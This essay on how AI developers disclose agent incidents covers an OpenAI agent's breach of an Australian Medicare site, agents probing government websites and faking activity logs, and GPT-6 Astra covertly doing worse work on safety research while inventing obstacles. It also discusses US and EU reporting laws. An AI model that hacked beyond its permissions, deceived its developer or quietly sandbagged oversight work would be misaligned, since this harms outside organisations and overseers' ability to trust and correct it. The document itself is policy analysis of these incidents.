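In June an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The site publishes statistics on health spending, and the agent had been researching medical costs. It obtained some non-public data, but the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

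The public learned of this on 24 September, 97 days later. Documents that the government tabled in parliament in November show where the time went. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates:

- The breach took place in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time.
- OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally by 12 August, up to 54 days later, after a review covering billions of agent runs.
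- OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, another 29 days later.
- Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach 14 days after that.

Some reports give other dates for the breach. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives 18 July, which is probably an error. The news service's later timeline gives 18 June, which fits the documents because it was still 18 June in the United States.

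Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government and called how it did so unacceptable. The 29-day delay is the hardest part to defend. OpenAI may have needed time to check what the agent had done, but it could have warned the agency first and sent the details later. It had published its long report on Hugging Face on 26 August, two weeks after its security team recorded the Medicare breach. That report covered a different group of agents, which was a reason to leave Medicare out, but readers would not have known that a government had also been affected.

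OpenAI sent its email to an address where the public can report security flaws, and the agency's staff did not see it until the next afternoon. The email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing. It also said that an OpenAI model had read internal files on the server, so a careful reader could tell that a breach had already happened.

This slightly resembles Uber's use of its bug bounty programme. Both companies used a channel meant for routine tips from outsiders to handle a serious problem of their own. But Uber paid hackers to sign a false statement, while OpenAI's email gave the victim true information that the victim did not have. Security researchers routinely write to addresses like the one OpenAI used, and there is no evidence that OpenAI hoped the email would go unread.

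The last two weeks of the delay came from the Australian government. Its staff had to confirm the flaw and secure the site, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The emails also show that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher said officials were not confident about what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. The government, like President Kennedy with his fact sheet in 1962, knew about somebody else's failure and had its own reasons to control when the public heard about it.

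It is hard to say whether OpenAI acted without prompting. It found the breach itself and told the agency before any outsider is known to have asked about it. But by early September outside researchers had published traces of agents that OpenAI later confirmed were its own, including visits to another Australian health agency's website. OpenAI could by then see that outsiders were tracing its agents' activity to Australia.

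The complaint did carry a more serious threat than anything the Soviet Union faced over its stranded probes. Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could be criminally charged and why Australia's own security agencies had not detected the breach. An honest email had led to a prime minister's rebuke and possible prosecution, which could discourage the next company from sending one. But Albanese complained mainly that the email was late, so a sensible company would send one sooner.

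### What outsiders found in public records

OpenAI's agents left traces on publicly readable websites. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found the first large set in early September on an obscure German wiki where agents had been posting messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) described activity discovered on other sites over the following week. Agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. On simple text-sharing sites, agents had exchanged more than 100 messages while working on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, these had permission to use the internet and did not have to escape from anything. OpenAI had not announced any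 of this activity, and critics called for rules requiring companies to disclose it.

Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, then searched the public records of a web security service. It published its first findings on 23 September, the same day in New York that Albanese spoke. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar agent activity going back to at least 6 March, about two months earlier than anyone had reported. It also describes three apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, a statistics site called Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

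The researchers linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the agents from the German wiki, but were less sure about New Mexico. The Australian attempt was on 20 and 21 June, one or two days after the Medicare breach, so it may have been a separate episode.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) also reported a failed attempt on a US Education Department website. Agents had sent it more than 200,000 requests on 17 June. The researchers inferred that the agents were probably trying to answer a question from a public test of web searching, because the requests matched it. The question asked which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of pupils reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying.

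Transluce could not see OpenAI's internal records, but it could tell from the agents' requests which facts the agents were looking for. Geoffrey Perry and his pupils had used much the same method to study Kosmos satellites.

The method cannot always establish who was responsible. More than 10,000 of the requests to the Education Department carried a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests OpenAI, but anybody could have added it. Cable and colleagues also found a series of failed attempts on Canada's national archives, which they declined to attribute to OpenAI with confidence. An AI developer could leave such a case unclaimed without saying anything false, much as Soviet authorities could deny that titanium spheres were theirs.

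Around 25 September, after Transluce's first findings, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed public information from the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. ABC News reports that the company's review found no evidence of a compromise. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) put the company's admission in its headline, but Transluce, an outside group, reported the attempted hack involving the Education Department that same day.

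OpenAI announced the next day that it was pausing the training of its most advanced models. The pause delayed OpenAI's own work, which a carefully worded statement would not have done, and it drew more attention to the failures.

Other investigators could repeat this kind of work quickly. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reported that the forensics start-up Asymmetric Security had identified 55 websites from which OpenAI's agents took data, most of it public, only days after beginning its investigation. If a small firm could find so much so quickly, OpenAI could not have expected such activity to stay hidden for long once people knew to look.

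But agents that never leave a developer's own network do not show up in anyone else's records. These investigations therefore provide little evidence of how often a developer's agents break internal limits, and a developer that improves its containment will also leave fewer traces for outsiders to find.

There is much less evidence about xAI and the Chinese developers. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes a volunteer's October post about xAI's Grok 4.5, two GLM models from Z.ai, and two models from MiniMax. During runs of public tests, the models tried to get around a website's restrictions, but none is known to have succeeded. Anybody with access to the models could have run the tests, so the developers may not have known about the attempts.

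As of early December, neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was known to have published a comparable report. That could mean that their agents caused no such incidents, that nobody looked for them, or that somebody found them and didn't disclose them. OpenAI also received most of the outside scrutiny after July, which makes its record look worse compared with those of less closely watched companies.

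### A count with a denominator

Most of these disclosures describe failures but omit how many tests went well. Ten break-ins would make an equally alarming story whether they happened in a hundred runs or ten million. Historians had to learn how many planetary probes the Soviet Union had launched before they could say that eight of the first ten failed to leave Earth orbit.

In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a count of unsanctioned actions by AI agents. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that the institute found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July, or about one run in twelve. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case they created fake identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

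The institute published its report a week after the last run. It had no product or share price to protect, and it was reporting on other organisations' models. But it had some reason to be embarrassed, because it had deliberately given the agents internet access and they had then bothered a real person.

Anthropic had also given a denominator, having found its first three incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly two thousand, but they measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that Claude behaved that much better in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic counted only runs in which a model got into a real organisation's systems, while the institute counted any unsanctioned action. The institute's agents also had internet access by design, whereas Anthropic's total included every run in which Claude could have got online, and in many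 of those it may never have done so.

The institute's figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 122 runs. Even if those runs were typical of such tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The figure also can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user's agent would misbehave, because it comes from a demanding cybersecurity test of models running without their usual safeguards.

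Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that people can study only the incidents that are disclosed. Their three main cases come from OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute, all of which published detailed accounts. A developer that publishes nothing does not appear in such research. Ranking companies by their number of known incidents would therefore partly measure their candour, and would favour companies that disclose less.

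Reporting incidents as a rate would help with this, but only if companies agreed on what to count. Otherwise a company could make its record look better by adding millions of harmless runs to the total, or by counting only the most serious outcomes.

### Faults that never left the company

The incidents so far involved other people's computers. A harder test of the Soviet comparison is whether developers disclose serious faults that leave no evidence outside the company, just as a rocket lost over Siberia left none that the public could see.

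Anthropic disclosed several problems in its post of 31 August. In February it had discarded three days of training on one of its most capable models, after the model learned to win rewards without properly doing its tasks. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it works hard to avoid because this could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It admitted that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors.

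Outsiders could not have seen these faults. But Anthropic was free to describe them alongside its repairs, which it suggested may have prevented worse incidents. It published the faults months later, as background to incidents that were already public. The faults are best described as near misses or internal defects, and companies in Dye's model publish mild bad news anyway.

OpenAI's report of 4 November, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), is stronger evidence against the Soviet comparison. Staff had noticed the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI then tested the model on matched coding tasks. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was presented as research into making AI more capable, but about 10% when it was presented as safety research. The model did not report that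 it was doing worse work.

OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. The company thought a model could arguably have refused some of these tasks openly, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The gap had grown during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

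This would have been very hard for an outsider to find. The model failed most of the items either way, so a single bad result would have looked like an ordinary mistake. Outside researchers with access to the model could have run the same comparison, but they would first have needed a reason to suspect a problem. OpenAI's staff had that reason because they used the model in their daily work.

The report is also damaging in a way that most of the other disclosures are not. An agent that escapes from a sealed test at least looks capable. A model that quietly does poor work on safety research has no such appeal to customers, and it makes its developer look unable to rely on its own tools. OpenAI also admitted that its monitors had mostly failed, which gave critics a reason to doubt its other assurances.

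OpenAI's disclosure of this fault is an exception to the prediction about undetectable failures, but only repeated disclosures would refute that prediction. The fault also did no known harm to anyone outside the company, and it would not count as an incident under the OECD's definition, although a model that covertly does worse work has arguably broken a limit that its developer set.

OpenAI was under unusual pressure when it published the November report. In mid-September it had gone beyond its August rules for escalating warnings and announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models acted without authorisation or evaded oversight, according to ABC News. Federal subpoenas followed. OpenAI may have published the report to keep its new promise, because it expected investigators to find the evidence, or because its researchers thought other developers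 needed the warning. It is unclear when staff first noticed the problem, and therefore how long OpenAI waited to disclose it.

### Weaknesses in encryption

In the last case, Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason to keep a secret. They had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and passwords, and had reported them to the US government.

In early December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies responded on 5 December with *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. It said the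 companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but it did not announce a pause.

The government therefore knew more than the public, which is consistent with the fourth prediction but would be poor evidence for the Soviet comparison. The weaknesses were in other people's systems, so they did not reflect badly on either company. Finding them was impressive, so a company interested only in prestige would have wanted to publish. But publishing the details could help criminals and foreign governments before engineers had replaced the affected systems, which can take years when millions of devices depend on them.

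The companies also said that they were withholding information and gave a reason, so readers of the joint statement know what kind of information is missing. TASS's announcements of Kosmos satellites gave readers no way to tell that anything was missing.

Secrecy of this kind still requires a good deal of trust, because outside cryptographers cannot check that the threat is not immediate. The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it may sometimes prefer that a weakness stay secret. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies.

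If Goldwasser is right, the case for withholding the details weakens as other people become able to find them, and it would disappear once engineers had replaced the vulnerable systems. Security could not explain a refusal by the companies and the government to publish after that.

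## Reporting laws and what they require

Developers disclosed almost all of the incidents of 2026 by choice or under outside pressure, because American law rarely required them to. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on reporting AI incidents, but by early December only California's was in force, and California officials had decided that the Hugging Face intrusion did not have to be reported. Even when the law requires a report, it can be nearly as short as the entries the Soviet Union registered with the United Nations for its Kosmos satellites, and the public has no right to read it.

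### One definition in three states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, came first. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It has four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its output), and this causes death or bodily injury.
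2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

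The first three categories all require actual harm. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, its developer would not have to report the theft under the first category unless somebody got hurt. A Soviet law written this way would have covered a rocket that fell on a town, but not one lost over empty forest.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the government and the public would usually know about such large disasters anyway. Only the fourth category can cover a near miss.

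### What goes into a report

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | Same as New York |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
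| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Open to public-records requests | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| First yearly summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
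| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

The New York details come from the amended bill published by the New York State Senate (2026), and the Illinois details come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Illinois's governor signed that act on 6 July 2026.

All three states require the same four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved a model in internal use. A developer does not have to explain which safeguard failed or how long its staff had known. It may add information later but does not have to. These laws also do not require it to tell the victim.

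These laws require slightly more than UN registration did, because a developer has to explain why an event qualifies as a reportable incident, while a Kosmos entry did not have to mention a failure. But anyone could read the UN register and compare it with tracking data, whereas the states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Officials may pass the reports to other parts of government. The public may eventually learn something from the yearly summaries, which combine the reports and leave out companies' names.

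California's first summary, due from January 2027, may contain very little. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the local news site Mission Local.

The penalties are also small. All frontier developers must report incidents, but the fines apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A company just above that line earns the maximum fine, $1 million, in less than 18 hours. If it thought it had a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the expected fine for hiding an incident would be at most $100,000. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million late in the drafting of SB 53, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

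SB 53 has produced more public information through a different requirement. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so outsiders can compare their promises with their conduct. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this model could not. The two sides could argue about this in public because both had read the same documents.

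The three laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is the closest they come to banning cover names. But they exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, and a vague headline about an intrusion that harmed one company would probably not count as a statement about catastrophic risk.

### The Hugging Face intrusion under the law

Arnold and Llerena analyzed the intrusion in July 2026, soon after OpenAI admitted its role. Nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth category could apply. For each of its conditions, they found reason to doubt that the intrusion met it.

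The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, which could count as deceiving OpenAI. But they might also have been using every available means to finish the task, and outsiders did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test measured hacking skills in a sealed environment and was not meant to provoke an attack on a real company, so Arnold and Llerena thought the exclusion arguably did not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, however, reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. The wording favours Arnold and Llerena's reading, because the exclusion covers only tests "designed to elicit this behavior", and a hacking test is not designed to make a model deceive its developer.

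The condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena thought an intrusion that caused limited financial harm was too far from mass injury or enormous property damage to meet it.

However, the definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents had just done both. A regulator could reasonably argue that a model that does these things on a small scale has shown a higher risk of doing them on a large one. But the developer decides first whether to file, and a company that read the law as Arnold and Llerena did would have had a credible defence for not filing.

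California's emergency office agreed that no report was necessary. Jonathan Snow, its deputy director for homeland security, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

Snow spoke on 10 August, 16 days before OpenAI's technical report and the outside review appeared. The review found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This considerably strengthens the case for deception, though it does not settle whether catastrophic risk had increased. It also illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main criticism, that a developer has to know whether its model was deceptive and dangerous before the duty to report applies, but finding that out may take a long investigation.

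The deadlines would have made little difference in this case. OpenAI announced its models' role a day after discovering it, sooner than any of the three laws would have required.

The deadlines might have mattered more for the breach of the Australian Medicare portal, if the laws had covered it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August and California's on 27 August. OpenAI did not email the Australian agency until 10 September. But the report would have gone to an American state office, with no duty to warn the Australians.

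The fourth category may fit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra better than it fits the intrusion. Staff were doing their ordinary jobs, not running a test designed to provoke the behavior, when they first noticed that the model was covertly doing poor work on safety research. Lawyers could still dispute whether the model had subverted OpenAI's controls or increased catastrophic risk. If OpenAI reported the problem to California, the state would not have to tell the public.

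### A broader duty in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition also requires harm, but much less than a billion dollars in damage.

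A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Its deadlines depend on what happened:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

Under the code, developers should also give much more detail than the American states require, including the chain of events, their response and an analysis of the root cause. They should mention related patterns they have noticed, such as near misses. They then send updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

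A developer that followed this code after the Hugging Face intrusion would probably have had to explain the warnings of May and June. But the European duty may not have applied, because the main model involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the AI Act mostly regulates models that companies put on the European market. OpenAI had released the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make it harder to argue that the act did not apply at all.

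The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. The European Commission was due to gain the power to impose these fines only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how developers will respond.

European reports are confidential too, so the code would mainly inform regulators. Arnold and Llerena note that the act lets the EU share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. American officials might then learn about an American company's failure from the EU, as the United Nations learned about some Soviet failures from the United States.

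### Securities and consumer-protection law

American companies also have disclosure duties that apply in every industry. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company listed on a US stock market must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. This disclosure is public, unlike a report to California.

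But the rule is written for companies whose own systems or data have been compromised. If a listed developer's agent breaks into someone else's server, the victim may have more to disclose than the developer. The event must also matter to investors. Google's parent company is so large that three break-ins during a test would be unlikely to meet that threshold, which may be one reason Google thought it had no duty to publish.

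Every American state has a law on personal data breaches, but these laws depend on what information was exposed, so they would not cover an agent that escaped its test environment and read nothing private. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it discovers in testing if there is no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors.

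The FTC, which investigated Uber's data security, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It could pursue a developer that hid known dangers or made false claims about its safeguards, though this power is better suited to misleading statements than to a failure to disclose.

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News reported that the agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

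### Does investigating companies make them quieter?

Anthropic and OpenAI had published more about their own incidents than any other developer. If investigators choose their targets from such disclosures, other companies are safest disclosing nothing. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less.

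The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI published its report on GPT-6 Astra in November, after the FTC had confirmed the subpoenas, so the investigation did not stop it. But a company that has already received a subpoena has less to lose by publishing, because investigators may obtain the documents anyway. The behavior of companies without subpoenas matters more, but if they published nothing, it would be hard to tell why.

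Government investigations also produce facts that companies would not volunteer. The outside reviewers of the Hugging Face intrusion had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation had worked. The FTC did not have to accept such limits, nor did California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who announced his own investigation.

Investigators could make companies less reluctant to disclose incidents by treating late or false disclosure more harshly than the original failure, as prosecutors did with Uber. They would also have to question companies that had published little. If developers expect the same demands for documents whether or not they disclose an incident, disclosure no longer makes an investigation much more likely.

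### How aviation collects near misses

Aviation has dealt with a similar problem for half a century. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

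The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports through the new Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA had expertise in aviation but no power to punish pilots.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and flies at the wrong altitude, but without a collision. The pilot sends NASA a report within ten days. NASA's analysts read it, may phone the pilot for details, and then remove anything that identifies the pilot. They date-stamp the part of the form with the pilot's name and return it as proof of filing.

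If the FAA later discovers the mistake on its own, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot can show that proof, the violation was accidental, and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Federal rules also prevent the FAA from using the reports as evidence against pilots, with the same exceptions.

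NASA had received about two million reports by the mid-2020s and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. It sends alerts about urgent hazards and publishes reports without names in a public, searchable database. The system has clearly persuaded people to report. Its effect on accidents is harder to measure because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period. NASA also warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often something happens, because reporting is voluntary.

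An AI incident reporting system built on this model would differ from the state laws in two ways. Individuals would file the reports, so an on-call engineer who had seen the agents' message board in June could have reported it without waiting for OpenAI to decide. The reports would also go to a body with no power to punish, whereas Illinois requires developers to send theirs to the attorney general, the official who can sue them for penalties.

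Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so readers could easily guess which company had lost control of 700 agents. NASA's method would work better for ordinary faults that several developers share, such as a test environment accidentally connected to the internet.

Aviation also treats accidents differently from near misses. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates serious accidents and publishes its findings, naming the airline. If AI regulators had followed the same rule, staff could have reported the May warnings confidentially, but the intrusion at Hugging Face would have led to a public investigation.

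### Outside audits and whistleblowers

A regulator that depends on companies' own reports needs a way to find out what they omit. SB 53 originally included outside audits. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that the audits would not have begun until 2030, and that lawmakers then removed them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that this left enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

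Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor has a right to the materials it reasonably needs, and the developer must publish the report, with some redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The outside reviewers at OpenAI had no such right.

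The Illinois audit checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks, not the separate section that requires developers to report incidents. An auditor would examine whether a developer had a process for identifying critical incidents and followed it, but would not directly check whether the developer had reported every reportable incident to the state.

Whistleblowers could help fill this gap, but California's AI whistleblower rules cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors late in the process. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late changes. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report a violation.

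Both protections are weak in the cases that matter most here. An employee who reports a failure is protected only if they believe that the company broke the law or, under the AI rules, that it poses a serious danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. If the company had no duty to report an escaped agent, it did not break the law by keeping quiet. The rules protect disclosures to managers and certain authorities but do not mention journalists, who were responsible for several of the disclosures of 2026.

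New York's AI law has no whistleblower section, but it lets the state office write further reporting rules, including on what developers must provide after an incident. The office could use this power to ask for causes and safeguards without a new law.

### Objections to a wider duty

The Frontier Model Forum's concern about trivial reports is serious. If agents misbehaved as often as they did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a law covering every unsanctioned action could produce an enormous number of reports. Anthropic could easily have followed a duty to report its four intrusions into real organisations' systems, but a duty to report each of the millions of records its filter flagged would have been useless.

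Arnold and Llerena suggest that reporting laws cover events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, or expose failures of safety and security. These categories would need tighter definitions, since a security failure can be anything from a weak password to an escaped agent. A rule based on whether an agent left its permitted environment or entered another organisation's systems would be easier to apply, but it would miss deception that stays inside a company.

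Wider reporting would also take up staff time during an emergency. Arnold and Llerena would let developers send a short notice first and the details after dealing with the problem. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports. Reporting would add little to the work developers already do, because a company has to investigate an escaped agent anyway to fix the fault.

A harder objection is that companies might avoid looking for incidents if finding one created a legal duty to report it. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records without being legally required to, and a badly designed law could discourage other companies from doing the same. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a developer cannot escape reporting by skipping the assessment. Lawmakers could also set minimum standards for monitoring agents and reduce penalties for incidents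 that a developer finds and reports itself.

Publishing technical details can help attackers, which is a good reason to delay some of them but not to hide that an incident occurred. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw its agents had used and could name the company publicly once a fix was available.

Large companies can also afford compliance more easily than small ones, so they may welcome rules that burden their rivals. The current laws limit this danger by covering only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and reserving the heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in revenue. Complying with different rules in each state could still become expensive, even for large companies.

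### OpenAI's request and the federal bills

OpenAI's position changed over the summer. On 15 July, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, praised the three state laws in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) and listed the reporting of serious safety incidents among their essential elements. He also warned against "mission creep" and a patchwork of state rules. The next day, Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its systems, which OpenAI's agents had caused. The laws OpenAI had endorsed did not clearly require anyone to report it.

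In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as the first major developer to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and testing, make developers monitor them for serious incidents, and require stronger cybersecurity throughout development. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) and *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also cover the request.

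The proposal would fix an obvious gap, but OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly, as those involving conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would include the attack on Hugging Face and probably the Medicare breach. It might not include agents that reached the internet in May without permission, or a model that quietly did poor work on safety research. It is better at covering the kind of failure that outsiders had already discovered than the kind they would struggle to find.

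State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It would have required developers to report when a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested, or when somebody stole its weights, but only if the event demonstrably increased the risk of very serious harm. Wiener may be right, but a developer could have disputed whether the intrusion met that last condition, as it can under SB 53.

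OpenAI made its request late in California's legislative year. Newsom had until 30 September to sign bills, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). At a hearing the following month, lawmakers questioned AI executives and called for broader safeguards (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026). In November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that California still had to ensure the government received enough information about serious incidents.

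One bill in Congress would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, even before it causes harm. Senators were also considering a "duty of care" that would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had proposed a broader federal framework, which OpenAI partly supported. When Merken and Scarcella surveyed the law in mid-September, there was still no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour.

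A federal law could replace the three state duties. SB 53 allows California to accept federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own. But Congress could also override SB 53 and require developers to report less than California does now.
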